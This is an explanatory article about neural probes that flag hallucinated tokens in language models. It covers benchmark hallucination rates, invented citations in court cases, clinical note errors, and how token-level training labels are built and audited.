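# Neural probes for detecting hallucinated tokens in language models, and their use in medicine and law

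## What a hallucination is and what a probe reads

A hallucination is fluent text from a language model that is false or has no support in the user's material. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They write false names, dates and citations in the same confident prose as true ones, so the wording does little to help readers tell them apart. A probe is a small classifier that can help detect hallucinations. It uses the numbers a model computes internally for each word to estimate the probability that the word is part of a falsehood. The model computes these numbers anyway, so a probe adds little computation, and the probability is available before the sentence ends. Researchers have trained probes on true and false statements since about 2023, but they still disagree about what the probes detect.

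### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. The name DEEPSEEK breaks into D, EEP, SEE and K. When Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds the name contains, it answered 2 or 3. Their paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, uses this splitting to help explain the error.

To write, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

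p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The model never goes back to revise an earlier token in this loop, and that alone can produce errors. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) gives the example of a sentence that opens "Pluto is the smallest". Each word is plausible, since Pluto used to count as the smallest planet, but few true endings remain. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 finished the sentence by calling Pluto the smallest dwarf planet in the solar system, when it is one of the largest. Similarly, once a model has written that a little-known town "has a population of", a number has to follow, whether or not the training text contained one.

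The model passes text through a stack of layers to predict the next token. It first converts each token into a list of numbers. Each layer then adds to these numbers in two steps. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step transforms the token's own numbers. The list after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so it produces about 131,000 hidden-state numbers per token.

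A token's hidden state can carry signs of error because attention adds information from the text before it. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi et al., 2025) gives the example of "born in 2002", where only the final token, "02", may be wrong. Those two digits are neither true nor false by themselves, but their hidden state also reflects the name of the person.

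### False against the world, or against a document

Whether a sentence is a hallucination depends on what it is checked against. The two common standards are facts about the world, by which a wrong birthday is wrong whatever the user typed, and a supplied document, such as an article the model has to summarise. A sentence can meet one standard and fail the other. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* with a passage in which a man named Deckard can now buy his wife, Iran, a Nubian goat. A summary stating that the Nubian goat is a British breed is true of the world but is a hallucination against the passage, which does not mention this. A summary stating that Deckard can buy a goat in Iran contradicts the passage.

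CH-Wang and colleagues call contradictions *intrinsic* and unsupported additions *extrinsic*, but Kalai and colleagues use "extrinsic" for statements that contradict the training data or external reality. Comparing two detectors' scores therefore requires first checking which standard their labels followed.

Errors also differ in whether they involve a false entity, such as a court case that no court decided, or a false relation between real things. Azaria and Mitchell produced many false relations by swapping values in tables, which gave sentences like "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". Hydrogen is a real element, but 34 is the atomic number of selenium.

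The difference matters for any detector that scores entity spans, which are runs of tokens that name one checkable thing. Obeso and colleagues justify scoring entities by arguing that incorrect claims typically contain "fabricated or misused entities", and the 34 would count as misused. The argument is weaker when the mistake is in a verb or an adjective. If a model writes that a drug raises blood pressure when it lowers it, every name in the sentence is correct, and a detector trained on names and dates may have nothing to flag.

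### Why models produce fluent falsehoods

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

Language models hallucinate partly because of pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict the next token of a huge body of text. A model can learn spelling and grammar because they follow patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) turn the text generator into a classifier that counts a sentence as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and as an error otherwise. They prove that the rate at which the model generates errors is at least about twice the rate at which this classifier is wrong. For a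 birthday the model has never seen, there are 364 wrong dates for each right one and no pattern to separate them, so the classifier must often be wrong, and the model must often generate errors. For such arbitrary facts, the hallucination rate should be at least the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays occur exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

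The theorem covers models fresh from pretraining whose probabilities are well calibrated, meaning they roughly match real frequencies. It does not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that looks up a fixed list of questions and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates. Xu and colleagues (2024), however, proved that no language model can be free of hallucination across all inputs, a result summarised in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026). The two results seem to differ on whether declining to answer counts as an error. One-off facts also do not explain all hallucinations. Invented references are a notorious kind, even though references to real books and articles usually appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database does.

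Later training stages could teach a model to abstain, but most of the benchmarks that developers compete on don't reward it. A typical benchmark awards one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, which is more than abstaining does. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it gets more than three quarters of its answers wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

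As a simple remedy, they also had Google's Gemini 3 Pro generate two answers and abstain if the two disagreed. Accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.61, but the score rose from 0.43 to 0.52 under a rule that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the remedy. Human feedback also discourages models from expressing uncertainty, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), because the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones to hedged ones.

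This pressure acts on the words the model produces. Signs of uncertainty may remain inside the model, so a probe is worth trying.

### The probe in three dimensions

Suppose a hidden state held three numbers instead of 4,096, and that for the token "02" they were (2, −1, 0.5). A linear probe has one weight for each number, say (0.8, −0.6, 1), and one constant, say −1.5. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds up:

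0.8 × 2 + (−0.6) × (−1) + 1 × 0.5 − 1.5 = 1.2

The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Here σ(1.2) is 0.77, so the probe gives "02" a 77% probability of being part of a hallucination. If the token "born" had the hidden state (0.5, 1, 0.2), the sum would be −1.5 and the probability 0.18. For token *i*, with hidden state **h**ᵢ, weights **w** and constant *b*, the general formula is

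pᵢ = σ(**w** · **h**ᵢ + b)

CH-Wang and colleagues and Obeso and colleagues both use linear probes. For Llama 2 7B, such a probe has 4,097 adjustable numbers, compared with the model's seven billion, and training on labelled examples sets them. The weights define one direction in the space of hidden states, and the score depends only on how far a hidden state lies along it. If the relevant information does not lie along a single direction, a linear probe will miss some of it.

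A probe has no access to outside sources and stores no facts of its own, so it can detect only what is already present in the model's hidden state. Researchers disagree about whether that is the truth of a statement or only the strength of the model's recall.

### Hits and false alarms

Someone has to set a threshold to turn a probe's probabilities into warnings. The table below uses a threshold of 0.5 and lists invented probe scores for ten entities in an imaginary answer about Marie Curie. An entity with several tokens gets the highest of their scores.

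| Entity in the answer | Correct? | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henri Poincaré (shared her physics prize) | No | 0.92 | Yes |
| 1936 (year of death) | No | 0.81 | Yes |
| Sorbonne (where she taught) | Yes | 0.66 | Yes |
| Vienna (place of death) | No | 0.58 | Yes |
| Polonium (element she discovered) | Yes | 0.53 | Yes |
| 1905 (year of her physics prize) | No | 0.30 | No |
| 1867 (year of birth) | Yes | 0.24 | No |
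| Pierre Curie (husband) | Yes | 0.15 | No |
| Warsaw (place of birth) | Yes | 0.10 | No |
| Nobel Prize in Physics (award) | Yes | 0.05 | No |

Recall is the share of hallucinated entities that the probe flags, here three of four, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of correct entities that it flags, here two of six, or 33%. Precision is the share of flagged entities that are hallucinated, here three of five, or 60%. Some papers report F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, which here is 0.67.

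AUC, short for area under the curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated entity scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. Four hallucinated and six correct entities make 24 pairs, and the hallucinated entity scores higher in 21 of them, so the AUC is 0.875. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Raising the threshold to 0.7 does not change the AUC, but it lowers recall to 50% and the false positive rate to zero, and raises precision to 100%.

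Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of entities that are hallucinated. If the answer contained 60 correct entities instead of six and the probe still flagged a third of them, there would be 20 false alarms and three correct detections. Precision would fall to 13%, while recall, false positive rate and AUC would stay the same.

Obeso and colleagues tested their labelling system, a language model with web search, by planting 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The system caught 729 of them, a recall of 80.6%, with a false positive rate of 15.8%.

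### From image networks to token scores

Probes began as a way of studying image classifiers. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear classifier to the output of each layer and measured how well it could name the object in the picture. In ResNet-50, a standard network, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they measured. The layers rearrange the information already in the picture into a form that a simple classifier can use, without adding any. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers because measuring with them doesn't change the network.

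Azaria and Mitchell tested whether the same kind of measurement could separate true statements from false ones. They assembled 6,084 short sentences on six topics and recorded a language model's hidden states as it processed each one. They then trained a small neural network on the hidden states from five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, the network classified 71% of sentences correctly for OPT-6.7B, an earlier Meta model, and 83% for Llama 2 7B. When they asked OPT-6.7B itself whether sentences were true, with a few solved examples in the prompt, it was right about 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

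Sentences generated by OPT-6.7B were harder to classify. On 245 of them, a classifier reading the last layer reached an accuracy of only 62%, though its AUC was 0.76. Accuracy was low largely because, with a cutoff of 0.5, these classifiers labelled most plausible sentences as true. Raising the cutoff to about 0.87, a value chosen using a held-out portion of the sentences, increased accuracy on the rest to 71%.

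Later work found weaknesses in this result. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, closely reproduced the original figures, then built a harder test from trivia questions that a model answered correctly in about half of ten tries. Average accuracy fell between 55% and 59%. This is close to a worst case because the models answered these questions inconsistently, but these are also the questions on which a user most needs a warning. According to *Truth is Universal* (2024), Levinstein and Herrmann found a more basic fault in the classifier, which had learned from affirmative sentences and failed on negated ones. Training on both kinds fixed much of this problem. The method is still in use, and *LUMOS* (2026) applies it with the layer chosen by AUC on held-out data.

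Azaria and Mitchell's probe made one prediction per sentence. CH-Wang and colleagues used probes that made one per token during generation, on tasks where the prompt contains the source: summarising news, replying in a conversation from a given fact, and describing restaurants from a list of attributes. Three annotators marked the smallest spans they would have to change to make each response faithful, and a token counted as hallucinated if two of them had marked it. In detecting whether a response contained any hallucination, the best probes reached an F1 of 0.75 on news, 0.94 on conversation and 0.90 on restaurants, compared with 0.55, 0.89 and 0.79 for a separate expert annotator. The conversation score somewhat overstates the probe's ability, since 70% of those responses contained a hallucination and random guessing at a tuned rate scored 0.79.

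The probes did poorly on tasks they were not trained on. Artificial errors were also a weak substitute for real ones in training. A restaurant probe trained on edited examples scored 0.71 on the model's own mistakes, the same as a coin-flip baseline. CH-Wang and colleagues left open whether more varied training data would fix these problems or whether no common signal exists.

Obeso and colleagues kept the token-by-token scoring but checked tokens against real-world facts instead of a supplied document, so that a probe could monitor long answers written without a source. They had medical consultations and legal advice in mind.

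## Why factual errors limit the use of language models in medicine and law

Doctors and lawyers are personally responsible for what they sign, so they have to check what a language model writes for them. How long that takes depends on how often the model errs and how easy its errors are to spot. Current models still make many errors on specialised questions. Web search has made invented sources much rarer, but the errors often involve citing a real source and misreporting what it contains. A professional therefore has to read the sources as well as confirm that they exist, and this can take up much of the time the model saved.

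### How often models err on professional questions

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, February 2026) measures language models' factual errors on questions chosen to be hard. The benchmark has 950 opening questions, with 250 each in law, medicine and research, and 200 in coding. Most of the legal questions come from an earlier study of legal research tools. The medical ones ask about published clinical guidelines, such as those issued by NICE in England. One asks about the role, mechanism and typical targets of protein kinase inhibitors in cancer treatment. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Every question includes an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim.

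An automated grader built on GPT-5-mini checks the answers in law, medicine and research. It extracts claims that have a citation and searches the web for evidence in up to five rounds. It opens the full text of pages and PDFs when necessary and keeps the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words. It then checks whether the cited source exists as described and supports the claim. A claim that fails either test counts as a hallucination, and the hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that fail. Coding answers rarely cite anything, so the grader judges each response as a whole and fails it if the code installs, imports or calls something that does not exist.

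To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of the three cited domains and checked five claims per answer, for up to 1,500 claims per model and domain. The table shows some of the hallucination rates, in percent.

| Model | Law | Medicine | Research | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.8 | 92.8 | 91.1 | 50.3 | 71.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0 | 85.9 | 84.1 | 31.7 | 61.9 |
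| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5 | 74.0 | 75.3 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 35.6 | 48.8 | 52.6 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 85.6 | 84.0 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0 | 29.2 | 29.6 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average error rate, about 30% with web search and 60% without. Search greatly reduced errors in medicine and research. In law, it reduced Claude's errors somewhat but did not reduce GPT-5.2's.

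The 85.6% for Claude in medicine counts true statements with wrong references as hallucinations, so it is not the share of its medical statements that were false. Without search, the model had to recall which document each fact came from. Under the stricter grading instructions for legal claims, a wrong year or page number fails the citation, and a claim fails if its source supports only part of it. The rows with web search are closer to how a professional would use a model, and roughly three in ten claims still failed there for the better of the two systems.

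The grader also makes mistakes. Two postgraduate students labelled more than 120 claims from ten research answers. The grader matched their consensus on whether a source existed in 97% of cases, but on whether the source supported the claim in only 88%. The students agreed with each other on support in 92.5% of cases. The grader is accurate enough to rank models, but a difference of two or three points between them means little. None of the ten answers was legal or medical.

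### Real sources, wrong contents

For research questions, Fan and colleagues reported false references separately from claims that the cited source did not support. Web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate of false references from 38.6% to 7.0% and its rate of unsupported claims from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, false references fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but unsupported claims fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%.

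For example, a model wrote that SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the right paper with the right details. But according to that paper, SimpleQA questions must have answers that do not change over time. A reader who checked only that the paper exists would have accepted the claim.

Part of the explanation is that the models could not open PDF files from the links they retrieved, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. Fan and colleagues also suspect that training data contains a paper's title far more often than its detailed findings, because the title appears all over the web while the findings appear only in the full text.

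Errors become more common in long conversations in the three domains with citations. Models base new answers partly on their earlier ones, including the mistakes, and about 4% to 20% of the false references from a first turn reappeared in later turns. More reasoning did not reliably reduce errors. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's error rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high, while Claude Opus 4.5's stayed near 45% at every setting. Models that reason more also write longer answers with more claims, which creates more chances for error.

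In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about artworks and papers, some real but obscure and others made up. Models often declined to answer questions about the made-up items. They guessed more on the obscure ones, probably because their training data contained some trace of them. This is a problem in medicine and law, where a professional might look up a rare disease or a little-cited judgment.

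### Newer models and what "hallucination rate" means

The models in that benchmark all date from 2025, and several generations have followed. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, covers the newer ones with AA-Omniscience, a set of 3,000 factual questions on business, law, health, science, software engineering and the humanities. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that at the test's launch in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly.

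The newer results look alarming at first. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59% and its smaller sibling GPT-6.2 Sol one of 55%, as Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports. In late October the rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). These figures do not mean that GPT-6.2 Astra gets 59% of questions wrong. The definition in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is

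hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, and measures how often it gives a wrong answer to them instead of admitting that it does not know.

Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 11% of the remaining 42%, or about 5% of all questions. The same calculation applies to the other two models. Accuracy for Claude Opus 5.5 is calculated from its net score of 48, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The last column excludes partial answers.

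| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 50% | 17% | 21% |

The last column matters most to a reader who has received an answer. About one in five of Claude Opus 5.5's answers was wrong, compared with one in 14 of Gemini 4 Carbon's. The questions test recall and are harder than everyday ones, because Artificial Analysis removed those that had become too easy.

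Which model is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If each correct answer counts as a gain of 1 and each wrong one as a loss of *c*, then per 100 questions Claude Opus 5.5 scores about 65 − 17*c*, Gemini 4 Carbon 58 − 5*c* and Gemini 4 Argon 48 − 2*c*. Claude scores highest only while *c* is below roughly 0.6. Above about 4, the most cautious model, Argon, is best, even though it answers fewer than half the questions correctly. A wrong drug dose can easily do more than four times as much harm as a correct one does good.

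Progress on this measure has been uneven. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the figure had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-6.2 Astra is back up at 59%. Developers' own figures can be very different. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which the company later changed (Fortune, 2026). A buyer can conclude very little from such a number without knowing which questions were asked and what the denominator was.

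### Legal research tools and legal agents

Vendors of legal software connect language models to databases of real cases, which should help with invented citations in particular. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested such tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters with more than 200 legal questions. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4 without a legal database. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that did not support it. The tools have changed since, but Fan and colleagues found the same kind of failure in newer models.

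Some newer systems work as agents, which plan a task, search legal databases and combine the results over many steps. In *LexAgentHallu*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested 18 such configurations on questions of Chinese law, including some built on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Between 89% and 99% of runs contained at least one of 27 kinds of error, which ranged from inventing a statute to skipping a step. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary legal work because the test was a stress test. For questions with a fixed answer, the researchers kept only those that six other models had each failed in all four attempts.

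The list of 27 types of error is more useful than the headline rate. Besides invented sources, it includes applying a real case wrongly, leaving out an exception to a rule, giving the wrong deadline and naming the wrong court. Agents also sometimes reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, which a lawyer who checks only the conclusion will not notice.

### Invented citations in court

Courts mostly deal with the crudest of these errors, citations to cases that do not exist. Damien Charlotin, a researcher profiled in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), keeps a database of decisions in cases where generative AI produced fake citations or other invented material. By June 2026, a public tracker had identified 1,598 such cases in the United States, up from roughly 200 a year earlier, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*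 (Voss, 2026).

Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports that by 4 November 2026 the database Courtready.ca had listed 284 Canadian decisions that mention a problematic use of AI. In 230 of them, someone had cited decisions that do not exist. The database listed 8 decisions from 2024, 104 from 2025 and 146 from 2026 up to late September. In 83% of the decisions that the legal publisher Lexum examined, the people involved were representing themselves. About 23% of the cases in the database led to a severe sanction, and the rest ended in a warning or no recorded sanction.

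In the United Kingdom, a tracker kept by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 confirmed and suspected cases of AI hallucinations or fake citations in October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). A Guardian investigation found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 alone, according to GSMinfo's *У британських судах знайшли десятки справ із вигаданими ШІ законами*. In one, a junior lawyer in a £16 million dispute between two oil companies relied on a judgment that a chatbot had made up. In another, an acting senior prosecutor cited a fictitious precedent.

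These counts are not error rates, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI. They also miss invented citations that no one noticed. Some of the growth must come from wider use of AI and from judges who now know what to look for. Even so, people were still citing invented cases in court filings in 2026, long after the problem became public knowledge.

### The duty to verify

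A lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for it, regardless of the tools used to write it. In US federal courts, this follows from Rule 11, under which a lawyer's signature certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law.

False citations can lose a client the case, as happened in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York. In June 2025 the defence lawyer filed a brief citing 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. When Judge Failla ordered him to explain, his response contained another false citation, and he then submitted a reply brief with one more invented case. He had found his cases through an internet search and put the brief through three rounds of AI review, but he had never checked the citations himself. On 5 February 2026 the judge found bad faith and entered a default judgment against his client. In October she also awarded $38,877.59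 in fees and costs against the lawyer, as Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) recounts.

The judge punished the lawyer for repeatedly refusing to verify his citations, though she did not object to lawyers using AI for research and writing. He had checked the citations with more AI, which did not satisfy his duty to verify them. By the same reasoning, a probe that scored all 60 citations would not have relieved him of that duty, though it might have helped him choose which to check first.

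In another New York case, involving the company LiveVideo, a magistrate judge recognized that AI had been used in drafting because of a leftover line that began "Here's a revised and more coherent version of the text". The first sanctions, in 2025, were for other misconduct, including a lawyer letting others file papers under his login. On 9 June 2026 the court granted a further sanctions motion in full after finding invented cases in later filings, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026). The court also saw the suit as part of years of vexatious litigation, so the invented cases were not the only reason for its decision.

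These errors don't show that lawyers should avoid language models. Droit-inc reports that Marie-Anne Paquette, chief justice of Quebec's Superior Court, observed in August 2026 that filings by people without a lawyer had become better written but also contained more fictitious references. Harvey LAB-AA, a benchmark of 120 legal assignments in 24 practice areas, gives no credit for work with a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. GPT-6.2 Astra passed at more than twice the rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and at about a sixth of the cost, according to OpenAI figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The ratio doesn't show how many assignments either model passed, but it does show rapid progress under a rule close to the one courts apply.

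### Errors in clinical answers and notes

In medicine, error rates vary widely with the task. They are low when a model summarises a transcript it has been given. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), clinicians labelled 12,999 sentences in notes that a model had written from transcripts of consultations. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences, but rated 44% of those hallucinations as major, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The notes also omitted 3.45% of the transcript sentences that belonged in them.

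Language models make factual errors much more often when the prompt itself contains a falsehood. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025, *Communications Medicine*) wrote 300 short patient cases and planted one invented detail in each, such as a fake laboratory test or disease. Six models accepted or elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of their answers. Warning the models in the prompt about possible inaccuracies reduced the average rate from 66% to 44%. Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, to zero made no significant difference. Fan and colleagues found the same on their own questions.

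This seems to conflict with their finding that models tend to decline questions about invented things, but the settings differ. A direct question about an unknown disease makes it easy to answer that no such disease exists. In a patient's record, the same name appears as an established fact alongside real symptoms and test results, and the model builds on it. The second setting is plausible because real records contain typing errors and outdated diagnoses.

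Models can also help clinicians catch their own mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some of the clinicians had a tool that read their notes during the visit and warned of possible errors. The tool used a model from OpenAI, which took part in the study. Doctors who later reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Patients' reports of how they recovered did not differ significantly between the two groups. The model commented on decisions made by clinicians who had just examined the patient, so a false statement by the model could affect care only if the clinician accepted it.

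Similarly, the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some advisory software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and does not have to rely primarily on the software. A model that states a dose without a source would have trouble meeting this condition. Showing a probe's score next to the dose would not help much, because a probability is not a basis the clinician can review.

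### What a missed error and a false alarm cost

Verification takes time. Students who labelled about 120 research claims for Fan and colleagues needed around ten hours, or about five minutes per claim. At that pace, a memo with 40 cited claims would take more than three hours to check. A detector could direct this effort to the claims most likely to be wrong, but it also makes errors, and their consequences differ between medicine and law.

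In law, a false alarm about a citation takes little time to resolve, because the lawyer only has to check that the case exists, which Rule 11 required anyway. An invented citation that the detector misses can lose the case, so a detector should flag citations generously. False alarms about what a case *means* take longer to resolve, because someone has to read the judgment.

A court can strike out a filing, but medicine has no equivalent remedy, and a missed error may reach a patient before anyone can correct it. False alarms can also do harm. A clinician might delete a correctly recorded penicillin allergy because a warning flagged it, and one who sees dozens of false warnings a day will stop reading them.

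The number of false alarms depends heavily on the base rate of hallucinations. Suppose a detector catches 80% of hallucinated items and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones. The table shows the results for the *Flycatcher* brief and for 1,000 sentences of clinical notes with the error rate Asgari and colleagues found.

| | *Flycatcher* brief | Clinical notes |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 60 citations | 1,000 sentences |
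| Hallucinated | 14 | 15 |
| Correctly flagged | 11 | 12 |
| Missed | 3 | 3 |
| False alarms | 5 | 98 |
| Precision | about 70% | about 11% |

With the same detector, seven in ten warnings are correct in the brief, but only one in nine in the notes. To match the brief's precision in the notes without losing recall, the false positive rate would have to drop from 10% to about 0.5%. Neither document would be safe to use unread, since three errors remain in each. Omissions are a further problem in the notes. A probe scores only the tokens a model has written, so it cannot flag an allergy that the model left out, whatever the threshold.

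## Labelling which tokens are false

A probe learns from examples, so its builder first needs thousands of answers in which every token is labelled as hallucinated or not. A probe trained on wrong labels learns the mistakes, and a test that uses them gives the wrong score.

### From prompts to labelled tokens

Obeso and colleagues wanted long answers full of checkable facts. They started with LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 prompts that ask for factual detail, but the answers were often vague and generic. So they built LongFact++, which has about ten times as many prompts. Most cover 1,000 narrow topics, such as how herpesviruses copy their DNA, with 20 prompts on each. About 1,000 others ask about research and request references throughout, 500 ask for biographies of well-known people, and 500 ask for the facts behind landmark US court cases. Every prompt ends with a request for as many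 specific names, numbers and dates as possible.

The target model, which the probe will monitor, then answers the prompts. For example, Llama 3.1 8B answered 8,000 prompts for training, with up to 2,048 tokens per answer. Its errors are natural because it was not instructed to make them.

Next, Claude Sonnet 4 reads each answer with access to web search. It copies each entity span, looks for evidence and labels the span "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". Its instructions require an entity to be both real and correct in context, so a real judge named in the wrong case should fail. They also tell it to ignore small technicalities and look for things the target model has "clearly bullshitted".

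Claude can also hallucinate while labelling. For example, it might correct the size of an investment by Accel Partners in an answer that never mentions the firm. A program therefore searches the original answer for each span Claude labelled and discards any that does not match exactly.

Finally, each token takes the label of its span. Suppose an answer contains "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1868". Claude should mark "Warsaw" as supported and "1868" as not supported, since she was born in 1867. The tokens of "1868" get a 1 and all the others get a 0. The words "was born in" lie outside every span, so they get a 0 without being checked.

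### Why entities, and what to do with the unverifiable ones

Older fact-checking systems such as SAFE and FActScore split an answer into claims and rewrite each as a standalone sentence. The Curie sentence would become one claim about the place and another about the year. The rewritten claims don't line up with the original tokens, so it is unclear which tokens to label. A claim is also incomplete until its sentence ends, which is too late for streaming detection. A single sentence can produce dozens of claims, each needing several searches. An entity, by contrast, has a clear start and end, and a probe can score it as it appears.

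False relations between real things are harder to label this way. Claude partly compensated by marking longer spans when it could not trace an error to one name. Half the spans in one test set had five tokens or fewer and nine in ten had 13 or fewer, but a few covered whole clauses, such as one explaining why the US Senate never ratified a treaty.

For training, Obeso and colleagues counted both "not supported" and "insufficient information" as hallucinated. This makes sense for fabrications, because a search for an invented journal article turns up nothing, not even a page stating that the article doesn't exist. Counting such spans as true would train the probe to miss the errors it is supposed to catch, and dropping them would remove many of the best examples.

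But true facts that are hard to find online, such as a minor official's year of birth, also get labelled as hallucinated. With enough of these errors, a probe could learn to flag obscure facts instead of false ones. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) found that labelling errors that depended on an example's content significantly hurt the detectors they trained, unlike random errors.

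### How many of the labels are wrong

In one of two main audits of their labels, Obeso and colleagues had a person check 50 random spans without seeing Claude's labels. The person's judgments matched Claude's on 84% of the spans. Because the sample was so small, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 71% to 92%.

The other audit tested Claude on planted errors. Its recall was 80.6%, and its false positive rate was 15.8% among the unchanged entities it marked. Claude correctly labelled every planted error that it marked as an entity, so it missed only the errors it hadn't marked.

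Even with these good rates, the labels are surprisingly noisy. Suppose 20% of 1,000 entities are false and Claude marks all the true ones.

| | Labelled hallucinated | Labelled supported | Never marked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False entities | 161 | 0 | 39 | 200 |
| True entities | 126 | 674 | 0 | 800 |
| Total | 287 | 674 | 39 | 1,000 |

Only 161 (about 56%) of the 287 entities labelled hallucinated are false. The "supported" labels are correct much more often. The 39 missed errors are among the unmarked tokens, which are all labelled 0.

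The human check is consistent with this. In the table, 835 of the 961 marked entities (87%) have the right label, close to the 84% found in the human check. Overall agreement can be high even when nearly half the "hallucinated" labels are wrong, because most entities are true and most of those are labelled correctly.

The accuracy of the "hallucinated" labels also depends on the base rate of false entities. If 10% of entities were false, only 36% of these labels would be right, and if 40% were false, 77% would be. Prompts that provoke many errors therefore give more accurate "hallucinated" labels, as well as more examples.

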